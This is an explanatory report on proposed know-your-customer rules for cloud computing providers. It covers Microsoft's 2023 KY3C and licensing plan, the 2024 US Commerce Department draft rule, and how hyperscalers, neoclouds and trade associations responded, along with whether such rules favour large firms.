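# Large cloud providers' support for know-your-customer rules, and whom such rules favour

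## What are know-your-customer rules for cloud computing, and whom would they cover?

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to verify who its customers are, assess the risk they pose and watch for suspicious activity. Banks have worked under such rules for decades. Since 2021 the US government has considered similar rules for cloud computing providers, which rent out computing power over the internet. Their customers can rent anything from a single web server to tens of thousands of the specialized chips that train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Supporters hope the rules would help governments learn who is behind a cyberattack launched from rented servers, or who is training a powerful model on rented chips.

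Supporters of know-your-customer rules include Microsoft, which runs one of the world's largest clouds and in May 2023 proposed a set of duties it called KY3C, for "know your cloud, your customers and your content". Large providers may support such rules because they are concerned about public safety, because they could already comply easily, or because the rules would burden smaller rivals more. These explanations can all be partly true. How plausible each one is depends on what a rule requires and which firms it covers, and the proposals differ on both even though they share a name.

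### From the bank to the data center

In the United States, know-your-customer rules for banks rest on the Bank Secrecy Act, which Congress strengthened after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The core of these rules is the customer identification program (CIP), which the law firm Mayer Brown describes in *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024) as a written procedure for collecting and verifying customers' identities. Egan and Heim worked out what each banking duty might become for a firm that rents out AI chips in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023).

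Before opening an account, a bank must identify the customer by obtaining at least a name, an address, an identification number and, for a person, a date of birth. A firm renting out large numbers of AI chips deals mostly with companies, so it would ask for each company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number, and a list of directors and senior managers.

The bank then checks the answers. For a person, it usually looks at a passport or driver's license, though it may instead compare the details with a credit agency's records or a public database. A company has to prove that it exists, for instance with its articles of incorporation. The law requires the bank to have a "reasonable belief" that it knows the customer's true identity, not certainty. The bank must also decide in advance what to do if it cannot form that belief, which may mean refusing, restricting or closing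 the account, or alerting the authorities. A firm that rents out chips would consult company registries at home and abroad. Egan and Heim expect few difficulties, since any sizeable customer has already given the same documents to its bank.

Articles of incorporation prove little about who ultimately owns or controls a company. Since 2016, US banks have therefore had to collect information on that person, called the beneficial owner, when a company opens an account. A related Treasury rule defines a beneficial owner as anyone who exercises substantial control over a company or holds at least 25 percent of it. For cloud providers, identifying the beneficial owner matters most for export controls, which limit the foreign buyers that may obtain advanced chips. A start-up registered in one country may belong to a parent company in another that could not lawfully buy the chips the start-up wants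 to rent.

The next step is to assess the customer's risk. Banks check customers against lists of known or suspected terrorists and look more closely at those they consider risky. Egan and Heim suggest that firms renting out chips check US sanctions lists and the Entity List, the government's register of foreign parties subject to special export restrictions. Other warning signs they name include funding of unclear origin, owners or board members with strong ties to a country of concern, large flows of data to such a country, and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models typically need.

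Monitoring continues after the account opens, but a cloud provider sees less of its customers' activity than a bank, which sees every payment. The provider knows how many chips a customer uses, for how long and in what arrangement, but it often cannot see what the chips are computing. Some providers sell "confidential computing" designed to prevent them from looking. A provider could still notice that a customer who had asked for chips to run a finished model was using them in a pattern typical of training a new one. Customers can also evade a threshold by splitting up their activity. When banks had to report cash dealings above $10,000 a day, people split their transactions into smaller ones, a practice known as structuring that Congress later made a crime. An AI developer might similarly divide a project among several accounts or several providers. Detecting a project split among providers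 would require those rivals to share customer information, which US antitrust law may restrict.

Last, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the government where the law requires one, and keeps identifying records for five years after the account closes. A chip-renting firm would report customers who match a government-defined high-risk profile, and keep records of whom it served and whom it turned away.

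Egan and Heim recount that regulators did not enforce banks' reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and that few institutions complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to a sharp rise in reporting. So a company's support for a KYC law is, by itself, weak evidence of the burden it expects to carry, because that burden also depends on enforcement.

Researchers see the cloud as a useful place to check who is doing large-scale AI work because so much of that work happens there. Most developers cannot afford to build the computing power needed to train an advanced model, so they rent it. Providers already count chip-hours for billing, and Egan and Heim point out that they can use those hours to estimate a customer's total calculations without reading the customer's code or data. A provider can also cut off a remote user at any moment, whereas a government cannot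 recall a chip once it has gone abroad. Checks on cloud customers would miss companies that train models in their own data centers, and Egan and Heim leave open whether such companies should keep equivalent records on themselves.

### Two kinds of rule

People use "KYC for the cloud" to mean two different policies. The broader one aims to stop cyberattacks and covers infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which means renting out processing, storage or networks on which customers run software they choose. According to Mayer Brown, foreign hackers like to work from American servers, which are reliable and attract less suspicion, and the hackers can switch servers before investigators catch up. Such attacks need very little computing power, so the rule must reach even the cheapest accounts, and the definition that the Commerce Department proposed in 2024 includes free trials. The rule targets foreign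 customers, but a provider can hardly tell which customers are foreign without asking all of them for some information.

The narrow kind of rule, such as Egan and Heim's scheme, applies only to customers who rent very large amounts of AI computing. They would set a threshold in total calculations, at first about the number used to train GPT-4, an OpenAI model that was among the most advanced of 2023 and cost an estimated $50 million to train. Customers planning to exceed the threshold would go through the full set of checks, and everyone else would be exempt. Egan and Heim rejected a rule for all AI work because they thought it would burden industry and give the government too much useless information. Their scheme therefore misses smaller models that can already do harm, including some that raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons.

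Much confusion arises because the 2024 US proposal combined identity checks for infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) accounts generally with a separate duty to report foreign customers who train certain large AI models. A provider could support one requirement and oppose the other. The two also affect different firms. A company that rents ordinary web servers to thousands of hobbyists would be covered by the identity-check rule but would probably never have a customer covered by the reporting rule.

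Egan and Heim expected the narrow rule to affect "a small number of customers for a small number of US compute providers", and named Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle and the chipmaker Nvidia as examples of firms with the resources to cope. That was a fair description in 2023. They also foresaw that a fixed threshold would cover more developers as training runs grew, which is one reason they wanted the government to revise it regularly. They did not discuss how quickly new providers of large-scale AI computing would appear.

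### The providers and their customers

The largest providers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run general-purpose clouds worldwide. These are chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, though Oracle is often included. The market analysts Synergy Research Group estimated that worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure was $168 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 55 percent in a year, and that the three leaders took 61 percent of it (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*).

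| Provider | Type | Market share, Q3 2026 | Latest quarterly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Hyperscaler | 26% | $46 billion |
| Microsoft Azure | Hyperscaler | 19% | $33.2 billion |
| Google Cloud | Hyperscaler | 16% | $30.7 billion |
| Oracle | Hyperscaler | 4% | $11.6 billion |
| CoreWeave | Neocloud | 2% | $3.7 billion |

The two columns do not match exactly, because companies define their cloud business differently from Synergy Research Group. The market figure also covers more than IaaS, since Synergy's *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (2026) includes ready-made software platforms and privately hosted clouds in the total. Both kinds of rule would cover hyperscalers, which sell to almost everyone, from governments and banks to students trying out a free account.

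Neoclouds are newer and usually smaller providers whose main business is renting out AI chips. Synergy Research Group's *Neocloud Market Forecast to Approach $400B by 2031* (2026) lists CoreWeave, Crusoe, Lambda, Nebius and Nscale among the leaders and puts neoclouds' combined revenue for 2025 at more than $25 billion. CoreWeave, the best known, increased its revenue from $229 million in 2023 to $5.1 billion in 2025. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company forecasts $13 billion to $13.3 billion for 2026. CoreWeave is not yet profitable and lost $709 million in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Some of its bonds have recently yielded more than 16 percent, a sign of how risky lenders consider it.

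Neoclouds have a larger role in AI than their 2 percent share of the cloud market suggests. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, sold $60.1 billion of data-center equipment to hyperscalers in its latest quarter and $47.5 billion to neoclouds and AI laboratories, according to *Squeezing Neoclouds Pushes NVIDIA Back Toward Its Rivals* (Tunguz, 2026). The second figure does not separate neoclouds from laboratories. Even so, regulators writing a rule for large AI computing can no longer assume that a handful of very rich companies hold nearly all the relevant chips.

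Neoclouds get much of their revenue from a few customers. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* attributes about 67 percent of that year's revenue to Microsoft, and no other customer accounted for as much as 10 percent. Most customers sign contracts for several years and pay for the capacity whether they use it or not, though CoreWeave also rents chips on demand. *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds' finances are under pressure* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the AI developer Anthropic committed about $45 billion to Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda in 2026. Verifying the identity of a customer like that is easy, and the lawyers on both sides will have done most of it before anyone signs. But a neocloud might know little about its on-demand customers.

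Small hosts, by contrast, rent out ordinary servers or web hosting to many customers who each pay little, often through an automatic sign-up page with no salesperson involved. The cost of a check would be negligible beside that of negotiating a billion-dollar contract, but it could take up a noticeable part of the revenue from such a small account. Small hosts have few or no customers doing large-scale AI work, so they would be affected almost entirely by the broad kind of rule. Their interests therefore differ from those of the neoclouds, even though both could be called "small providers".

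Resellers rent capacity from a provider and rent it out again under their own terms, so the provider's customer is the reseller, and the provider may not know who the actual user is. Mayer Brown notes that foreign resellers generally do not keep track of who their customers are, which is why US officials wanted the know-your-customer duty to extend to resellers. Egan and Heim would likewise have firms that rent out chips look into anyone to whom a customer sublets them.

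Some hyperscalers also rent capacity from the neoclouds they compete with. CoreWeave names the hyperscalers as its main competitors and says several are also customers. TeleGeography's *The Hyperscaler AI Arms Race* counts Microsoft and Google among the biggest customers of the specialist chip clouds, and attributes this to shortages that even the largest companies could not overcome alone. Microsoft's contract with Nebius commits it to pay up to about $17.4 billion over five years, according to The Energy Mag's *Microsoft Committed $7 Billion Upfront in Nebius AI Deal* (2026). Where Microsoft provides rented capacity to its own clients, the neocloud has to verify only Microsoft, and Microsoft has to verify those clients.

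This interdependence makes it harder to read Microsoft's support for KYC simply as an attack on neoclouds, since a rule that crippled them would have damaged Microsoft's own supply of chips. That argument may be getting weaker. Blanco (2026), in *Microsoft recorta neoclouds*, relays a CNBC report from November 2026 that Microsoft is cutting its list of neocloud suppliers as it builds more of its own infrastructure.

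### Main dates

- January 19, 2021: President Donald Trump signs Executive Order 13984, directing the Commerce Department to require US IaaS providers to verify their foreign customers.
- October 30, 2023: President Joe Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on AI, which adds duties concerning foreign resellers and foreign customers who train large AI models.
- January 29, 2024: The Commerce Department publishes a proposed rule to carry out both orders.
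- January 2026: The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, issues an export rule bearing on remote access to AI chips, meaning their use over a network.
- November 2026: BIS issues a further export rule bearing on remote access.

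## What did Microsoft propose in 2023?

On May 25, 2023, Microsoft published *Governing AI*, a plan for regulating AI with a foreword by its president, Brad Smith. The third of its five recommendations, which concerns new law for AI, includes a know-your-customer duty as part of a licensing system. Microsoft proposed that governments license the most powerful AI models and the data centers that train and run them. The licenses matter more for competition than the customer checks do, because a license determines who may sell computing power at all, while an identity check adds to the cost of selling it.

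### Three layers of rules

Several firms may contribute to a single AI service, and Microsoft wanted the law to give each duties suited to its part. Microsoft grouped the technology into applications, models and data centers.

Applications are the programs that people use, such as the chatbot ChatGPT. For these, Microsoft mainly wanted governments to enforce existing law. For example, laws that bar banks from discriminating in mortgage decisions apply whether a loan officer or software decides.

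Models are the trained systems, such as GPT-4, that applications are built on. Microsoft wanted new legislation for the few models it called "highly capable", and a new agency to administer it. The week before, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for a licensing system of this kind, and Microsoft endorsed his request. A developer would have to notify the regulator before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, have people inside and outside the company test the model before release, and monitor it afterwards.

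Data centers are the lowest layer in Microsoft's proposal. The most powerful models need huge numbers of specialized chips in one place, and few sites have that many, so a regulator could enforce the rules on models by controlling those sites. Microsoft compared its proposed license to the regulation of telecommunications networks.

At first, a model would count as highly capable if its developer had used more than a set amount of computing power to train it. Microsoft considered this measure imperfect because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power. It wanted governments to move quickly to a measure of what models can do. Unlike Egan and Heim, Microsoft suggested no number for the threshold, so nobody could tell how many developers or data centers would need a license.

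### Who must know what under KY3C

The three duties in KY3C fall on different firms.

| Duty | Who carries it | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Know your cloud | The developer of a highly capable model | Use a licensed data center, whether a supplier's or its own |
| Know your customer | The developer, application provider or cloud operator, depending on the case | Know who is using the model, at least for sensitive uses |
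| Know your content | The firm that offers the AI system to the public | Label video, audio and images that AI has made or altered |

Only the "know your customer" duty resembles what banks do. Under "know your cloud," the buyer checks the seller, and this is the duty that would steer business toward licensed providers. "Know your content" is a labeling rule and doesn't involve anyone's identity.

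Microsoft applied the customer duty only to customers who access a powerful model, and only "in certain instances", such as sensitive uses. Someone renting a server for an online shop would fall outside it, so a small host would have had less to fear from KY3C than from the broad US proposal of 2024. Egan and Heim's scheme concentrates on customers who train large models, whereas Microsoft was mostly concerned with people who use a finished model, for instance to commit fraud, though its duties for data centers included a suggestion about training.

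### The data center license

To get a license, the operator of an AI data center would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture". Microsoft did not specify any of these standards. It wrote that operators would also "potentially" have to show that they complied with export controls, but a chart in the same paper lists export compliance as a condition without that qualifier.

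Once licensed, the operator would have continuing duties:

- protect the models it hosts from attack, and exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator;
- in sensitive cases, know the customers who access those models;
- help the government enforce export controls as these develop;
- be able to step in if AI that runs critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, malfunctions and the application's own safeguards fail.

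Microsoft also suggested what it called "one possible approach". Operators would report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run, and the regulator would investigate. The operator's usage records would show that a large run was under way, and the customer checks would give the regulator a name to compare with its list of licensed developers.

This suggestion is the closest in the paper to what the US government later attempted. By September 2023 the White House was considering a rule that would make cloud companies disclose customers who bought computing power above some threshold, as Matsakis reported in *White House could force cloud companies to disclose AI customers*. Microsoft's influence on the October executive order is hard to judge, because researchers such as Egan and Heim were also proposing similar reporting requirements that year.

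### Who would collect the customer data?

The paper's largest gap concerns services that several firms provide together. When Microsoft sells an application that uses a model in its own data center, it deals with the user directly and can do any checking itself. But suppose a start-up sells a chemistry assistant built on another company's model, which runs on a neocloud's chips. The user has an account with the start-up and has probably never heard of the neocloud.

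In his foreword, Smith gave the duty to whichever company has a direct relationship with the customer, here the start-up, but a later chapter gives it to the cloud operator in sensitive cases, here the neocloud. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and wrote that deciding who should collect and keep customer data would need "more thought and discussion". Smith (2023) was no more definite four months later in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, his written testimony to a Senate subcommittee. He named cloud operators first and added that developers and the operators of sensitive applications might have to know their customers too, "depending on the scenario".

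The choice of who does the checking would affect competition. If the start-up has to do it, its few employees take on a compliance task. If the cloud operator does it, the start-up must tell its supplier who its customers are, and a supplier such as Microsoft may sell a competing application. A company that owns all three layers avoids both problems. Smith told the senators that privacy would need protection, but neither he nor the May paper proposed any limit on a cloud operator's commercial use of the names it collected.

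### Would the license have favored Microsoft?

Microsoft was unusually well placed to obtain a license. It had built a supercomputer west of Des Moines, Iowa, exclusively for OpenAI, in which it had invested since 2019. Microsoft said the machine had more than 10,000 advanced AI chips and was among the world's five most powerful supercomputers when it opened. OpenAI developed GPT-4 there, and Microsoft's Azure cloud then ran the model for customers. Any license for data centers that handle frontier models, the most advanced ones, would have covered Microsoft from the beginning.

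Microsoft also offered to help governments set the threshold, write the license requirements and enforce them. Governments had reason to accept, since very few organizations had ever run such a system. But a company that advises on license requirements will naturally draw on its own practices, so the requirements may fit its data centers better than a newcomer's, even if nobody intends that.

Other passages suggest that Microsoft did not want to reserve the market for companies like itself, but less strongly than they first appear to. The paper states that a licensed operator need not be a hyperscaler, but that sentence concerns AI that controls critical infrastructure. The alternative Microsoft had in mind was an infrastructure operator, such as an electricity company, that builds its own facility. Microsoft did not give the same assurance about data centers for frontier models.

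Microsoft wrote that licensing would ensure that developers had "several vendors from which to choose", but it did not explain why. A license requirement cannot create suppliers directly, and it excludes any that fail to qualify. It might, however, help a little-known neocloud by giving it an official credential to show developers who worry about theft of their models. Whether that benefit would outweigh the burden of qualifying depends on the standards, which Microsoft left for later.

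Developers could also build their own cloud if they met the same standards. This would protect them from dependence on hyperscalers, but only if they could afford to build data centers. Smaller developers would have to rent from a license holder. The paper contains no exemption or lighter license for small operators and no estimate of the cost of compliance.

### From white paper to Senate testimony

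In June 2023 Microsoft promised to help its business customers with AI regulation, and it later said this included help applying know-your-customer principles. In July, when leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, Microsoft added some of its own. These included support for licensing highly capable models and for "an expanded 'know-your-customer' concept", according to the British edition of Microsoft's *Governing AI*. Promising to support these policies did not oblige Microsoft to verify any more of its own customers in the meantime.

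Smith presented the plan to the Senate on September 12, 2023. He supported a framework for AI legislation, drafted by Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, that included licenses for high-risk AI and an independent oversight body. In his written testimony, Smith made the customer check a requirement of the data center license, whereas the May paper had described it as a duty that applied in certain cases after licensing. He dropped export compliance from the license conditions but still recommended new export controls alongside the license.

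Smith also described knowing customers in cybersecurity as something leading cloud providers already did, using digital indicators and machine learning to find attackers, close their accounts and screen new accounts for fraud. These checks look for suspicious behavior and can work without a passport or a company registration. This difference from identity checks helps explain why Microsoft could promote KY3C and then, in April 2024, object to "burdensome and ineffective data collection requirements" in the US proposal, as Friedman (2024) reported in *Microsoft argues for targeted know your customer requirements for cloud service providers*.

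At the hearing, Smith called licensing "indispensable" in certain high-risk scenarios, according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025). Senator Jon Ossoff asked what would need a license: training a model, selling it or using it. Smith said it should mostly be a license to deploy. He compared a new model to a new aircraft, which Boeing may build but an airline cannot fly until the government has certified it. Developers might also have to tell an authority when a training run begins and ends. This was somewhat milder than the May paper, which described a license "to develop or deploy".

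Smith also gave the license a role in foreign trade. In his example, the US government might let Nvidia ship chips to a country it had some doubts about if the chips went to a licensed data center run by a trusted company, with customer checks and a ban on certain uses. The license would then help American cloud companies sell abroad, so Microsoft could gain from customer checks even if they did not hurt smaller rivals.

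William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, was more doubtful. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee's panel that no company or country controls a chokepoint in AI, and that developers who could not create a model in the United States would create it elsewhere. He also wanted academics and entrepreneurs to be able to release models "without huge barriers". Nvidia sells chips to clouds of all sizes, so it had a commercial reason to resist limits on who could use them. Dally's argument counts more against licensing the training of models than against Smith's proposal, because he agreed that governments could effectively regulate deployment.

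### The charge of self-interest

Suspicion of Microsoft's motives began the day it published the plan. Fortune (2023) predicted controversy and reported that some people feared "regulatory capture", in which large companies gain control over the rules that are supposed to restrain them. The Washington Times (2023) instead described the plan as Big Tech turning to "big government", and pointed out that it came soon after Microsoft executives had met senior Biden administration officials. This objection to more bureaucracy would apply even if every cloud company could comply equally well.

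After the Senate hearing, an interviewer from GeekWire, a technology news site, put it to Smith that only some companies would have the lawyers and money to get through licensing. Smith called this a critical point and said that a system open in effect to only a few companies "would be a huge step backwards". He wanted to reserve licenses for the most powerful and consequential uses of AI, and said that governments should think hard about how onerous to make the process. He had told Ossoff much the same at the hearing.

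Smith's answer makes it harder to claim that Microsoft openly sought a closed market, but it offers small cloud providers little protection. Limiting licenses to the most powerful models would spare a start-up with a modest model or a university laboratory. However, under the May plan even a small neocloud would need a license for its data center if it wanted to host a frontier model. Smith did not propose a simpler application, shared audits or public money to help such firms comply.

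Smith conceded in his written testimony that licensing could affect open-source models, which anyone can download and run, and that the details needed careful thought. At the hearing he imagined a university researcher releasing a small, cheap model that could help someone design a dangerous virus. A rule aimed only at the largest models would miss it. Smith's partial solution was to build safety controls into Microsoft's data centers so that open-source models could run there without causing harm. These controls would not affect copies running elsewhere, and they might make Microsoft's cloud a more attractive place to run open-source models.

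### Later versions

Microsoft adapted *Governing AI* for other countries. The Japanese edition, from autumn 2023, keeps the chart in which Microsoft calls for licensed models in licensed data centers, and the remark about hyperscalers and critical infrastructure.

The British edition, which seems to date from early 2024, also keeps the chart and KY3C. In its main text on powerful models, Microsoft asks for "new regulations", where in the original it had asked for "new regulations and licensing". This is probably a change of emphasis, since Microsoft still included licensing in the same document's list of elements it wanted in an international code for the G7 countries. The British government preferred to rely on existing regulators for each industry, and Microsoft welcomed that approach for applications, so it had reason to say less about a new licensing body.

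By the summer of 2026, the American debate had moved to whether the government should approve models before release. In June, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two of its most advanced models because of a cybersecurity risk. One of them returned to the market in early July. *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Smith thought the government was right to act but had only one tool available. He still believed someone should assess frontier models before release, and he wanted light but clear rules, saying that "without rules, businesses can't plan."

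Microsoft thus still supports assessing models before release, as it did in its 2023 plan. Smith did not mention KY3C or data center licenses in the interview, so it is unclear whether Microsoft still wants them. Nolan notes that an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models and explicitly avoided formal licensing. Three years after Microsoft's paper, the United States still had no licensing system of the kind the paper proposed.

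## How did providers respond when governments drafted binding rules?

Through 2023, companies could support customer checks without knowing what a law would require. Then, on January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department published a draft regulation with detailed duties and criminal penalties. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and several trade associations asked for large changes, and some associations wanted the department to drop the draft's central requirement. The department appears never to have finished the rule. Later in 2024, California's legislature passed a bill requiring a much narrower customer check, and industry associations opposed that too.

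### What the Commerce Department proposed

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have covered US companies of any size that sell infrastructure as a service (IaaS), and would have treated American resellers as providers. It would not have treated American companies' foreign subsidiaries as providers, which mattered most to companies with large operations abroad. A subsidiary that resold its parent's capacity might still have had duties as a foreign reseller.

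The department interpreted "infrastructure" broadly to include content delivery networks, which store copies of web pages close to visitors; proxy services, which relay a user's traffic; and services that translate a website's name into a numerical address. It excluded companies that only register website names.

Each provider would have written its own customer identification program (CIP) to suit its services and customers. Every program had to meet a minimum standard, under which the provider would:

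- collect each applicant's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and the internet addresses from which it used the account;
- work out whether the applicant and its beneficial owners were American or foreign;
- verify the foreign ones, with documents or by other means, well enough to form a "reasonable belief" about who they were;
- decide in advance what to do if verification failed, and how to help legitimate customers who failed it by mistake.

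This follows the banking model closely, except that it doesn't require an identification number, which banks must obtain. Earlier commenters had convinced the department that checking national identification numbers would burden cloud providers too much. The department also let American resellers adopt the program of the provider they bought from, and asked whether small resellers would still struggle.

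According to comments from BSA (2024), a trade association for software companies, the draft rules would also have required providers to keep records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account. Every year, providers would have had to certify their programs to the department and report how many customers they had.

A provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran its own identification program. The provider had to act against the account of any reseller it learned was not making a good-faith effort to keep attackers out, and to end the relationship within 30 days if the reseller did not fix the problem.

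Providers would also have had to report any transaction they knew of that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with capabilities useful in cyberattacks. The department defined knowledge to include having reason to believe something and deliberately avoiding the facts. The report would have identified the customer and given the estimated number of calculations, the expected start and end dates, and details of the customer's training methods and cybersecurity. The draft set no computing-power threshold for a large model. The department planned to publish technical conditions later and update them as the technology changed.

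A civil fine could reach $250,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction. Criminal penalties went up to $1 million and 20 years in prison. The Commerce Secretary could also have ordered providers to block or restrict the accounts of particular foreign customers, or of all customers from a country where attackers made heavy use of American servers.

### Microsoft and Amazon

The department had first asked for views on identity checks in September 2021, and received 21 comments. Commenters generally supported verifying all prospective customers, though some doubted that this would stop skilled attackers. Other industries also commented, so this general support shouldn't be read as early support from cloud providers. The i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) cites the Motion Picture Association, which represents film studios, among those that wanted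 web hosting and domain registration to count as infrastructure.

The 2024 draft drew far more attention, receiving nearly 500 comments according to *BSA’s Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers* (Friedman, 2024).

Microsoft filed on April 29, the last day for comments. It wanted to remove the data collection it called "burdensome and ineffective" and have providers gather only the information with the greatest potential to help, as Friedman reported. This was consistent with the narrower customer duty in KY3C, so the objection does not show that Microsoft's earlier support was insincere. That support evidently did not extend to every identity check that a government might call "know your customer".

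AWS was more hostile. Friedman (2024), in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, quotes its view that the rule would work against the government's national security aims. AWS thought customers might move to foreign cloud providers or to their own less secure servers, and that providers would divert effort from better defenses. It also asked the Commerce Department to clarify the rule.

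The rivals in AWS's argument are foreign companies. A rule that binds only American providers gives those companies an advantage, and a hyperscaler that sells worldwide could lose a lot of business to them. Even if the rule had hurt small American hosts more than AWS, any customers AWS won from them might have been worth less to it than the foreign customers it risked losing.

Google, Oracle and the neoclouds do not appear to have publicized any filings of their own, though the nearly 500 comments could include some. The neoclouds' apparent silence is hard to interpret. They were small companies in early 2024, and they may have lacked the staff to lobby or expected little trouble from a rule aimed mainly at ordinary servers. Google's and Oracle's trade associations did respond, and they took different positions.

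### The trade associations

Of the associations that commented, BSA was the most favorable to customer checks. It listed Microsoft and Oracle among its members in 2024, but not Amazon or Google. It wrote that know-your-customer requirements could "play an important role" in AI policy if they were aimed at the most highly capable models. It expressed no such support for the broad rule against cyberattacks, and it asked the department to address AI and cyberattacks in separate regulations.

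BSA proposed that the AI duty apply only when a foreign customer used a very large, fixed amount of computing power, such as 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), the figure in President Biden's October 2023 order. BSA conceded that such a threshold would miss powerful smaller models and might catch customers who used the computing power for something else. It still preferred a number to the draft's definition, under which providers would have to judge whether a model they often could not inspect might help with social engineering or misinformation.

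BSA also wanted the foreign customer to file the report, with the provider only checking that the customer had done so. Its main argument for this was that the draft would force providers to break the Stored Communications Act, which, with narrow exceptions, bars cloud companies from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant.

This would have given cloud companies a smaller role than Microsoft's 2023 suggestion, under which data center operators would report large training runs themselves. BSA represents about 40 companies with different interests, so the change may not have come from Microsoft. But BSA's members benefit from its lobbying whether or not they agree with all of it.

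BSA mostly asked for changes to the details of the broad rule. It wanted providers to be able to open accounts before they finished verifying customers, to keep records for at most 90 days, and to update the department only when their programs changed significantly. It also wanted the department to drop the criminal penalties and the duty to judge the good faith of foreign resellers.

BSA told the department that the identity checks would probably go "far beyond existing company processes" and would require staff to evaluate documents in many languages and look up the owners of every customer. The department believed that many providers already collected the necessary information. Both may have been right, since a provider can collect a customer's name and payment details without investigating who owns the company. BSA had a reason to emphasize the difficulty, but its statement is still some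 evidence against the view that Microsoft and Oracle could have complied with almost no effort.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) opposed the broad rule more thoroughly. It said its members included major IaaS providers and cited Google Cloud as a recognized leader in security, so its filing gives some idea of what Google would accept. CCIA supported fighting cyberattacks but did not endorse customer identity checks as a way to do so. It preferred programs in which providers commit to detecting and stopping abuse. The draft offered such programs only as a way to get an exemption.

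CCIA also questioned whether the department had the authority to issue the rule. The government relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president, during a national emergency, regulate transactions that involve a foreign interest. CCIA argued that the rule would in effect regulate purely American transactions, since providers would have to question every customer to find the foreign ones. The same objection would apply to almost any check on foreign customers. CCIA further objected that the Act forbids regulating the exchange of informational materials, which content delivery networks help to carry.

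CCIA also raised privacy concerns. It expected the data collection to conflict with European law and the privacy laws of 16 American states. It also warned that other governments might copy the rule and use the records to find dissidents and journalists.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (i2Coalition) represents cloud providers, web hosts, data centers and domain name companies. Most of its members are small or medium-sized, so its filing is the best evidence of what small hosts wanted, although the coalition also represents other companies. It asked the department to withdraw the rule and consider other strategies.

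Much of the i2Coalition's argument concerned the definition of infrastructure. The draft covered services that let customers run software that is "not predefined", but did not explain what "predefined" meant. The coalition feared that a blogging platform might have to identify everyone who wanted to start a blog. The department had also said the definition included proxy services. If that meant virtual private networks, which encrypt a user's internet traffic, the rule would have covered services on which customers cannot run their own software.

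The coalition also said that a vague rule could affect large and small firms differently. Providers that could afford it would protect themselves by collecting more information than the law required. Those that couldn't, mostly small and medium-sized businesses, would have to operate under "constant legal uncertainty". A small firm might therefore not know that it was breaking the rule until the government fined it. The coalition was an interested party, but its prediction identifies a disadvantage for small firms that an estimate of the cost per customer would not include.

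If the department went ahead anyway, the i2Coalition wanted clearer definitions and safe harbors, meaning steps a provider could take to be sure of complying. For AI training, it wanted to let providers rely on what customers certified about their own models. It also objected to the department's plan to set the technical conditions for large models by publishing them without first inviting comments.

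Two broader associations took similar positions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) preferred good security practices to customer identification, and wanted separate regulations for cyberattacks and AI and an assessment of the costs for small businesses. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) supported the aim of combating cyber threats but objected that the definitions were too broad and the compliance requirements burdensome. The i2Coalition also joined other associations in a letter asking the department to reconsider, so groups representing small and large firms were to some extent lobbying together.

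| Provider or body | Support in principle | Broad identity-check rule | AI training reports | Main changes sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, for users of powerful models (2023 plan) | Wanted it narrowed | Suggested in 2023 that operators report large runs | Collect only the most useful data |
| AWS | Not reported | Called it ineffective and counterproductive | Not reported | Clarify the rule |
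| BSA | Yes, for the most capable models | Too broad | Acceptable above a high threshold, if customers report | Separate AI rule, shorter record-keeping, no criminal penalties |
| CCIA | For the aim, not for identity checks | Opposed | Opposed as drafted | Rely mainly on abuse-deterrence programs |
| i2Coalition | For the aim, not for identity checks | Withdraw it | Unworkable as drafted | Failing withdrawal, clear definitions and safe harbors |
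| U.S. Chamber of Commerce | Preferred security practices | Preferred an alternative | Separate regulation | Split the rule, assess small-business costs |

### Different degrees of opposition

The large cloud providers responded differently. Microsoft, which had itself proposed customer checks, asked for a narrower version, while AWS argued that the government's approach would backfire. BSA, whose members included Microsoft and Oracle, could accept a check on customers using the most computing power. CCIA, which held up Google Cloud as an example, offered no comparable support. They all wanted to do less than the draft required, and on this they largely agreed with the small firms' association.

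Microsoft and AWS used money and political goodwill to oppose large parts of the broad rule. If the hyperscalers had wanted it as a barrier against small hosts, they could have supported it or said nothing. The opposition is therefore fairly strong evidence that they did not want this rule for its effect on small rivals. It is weaker evidence about customer checks in general, because a company may oppose a rule that is expensive for everyone and still welcome one that it can satisfy more cheaply than its competitors.

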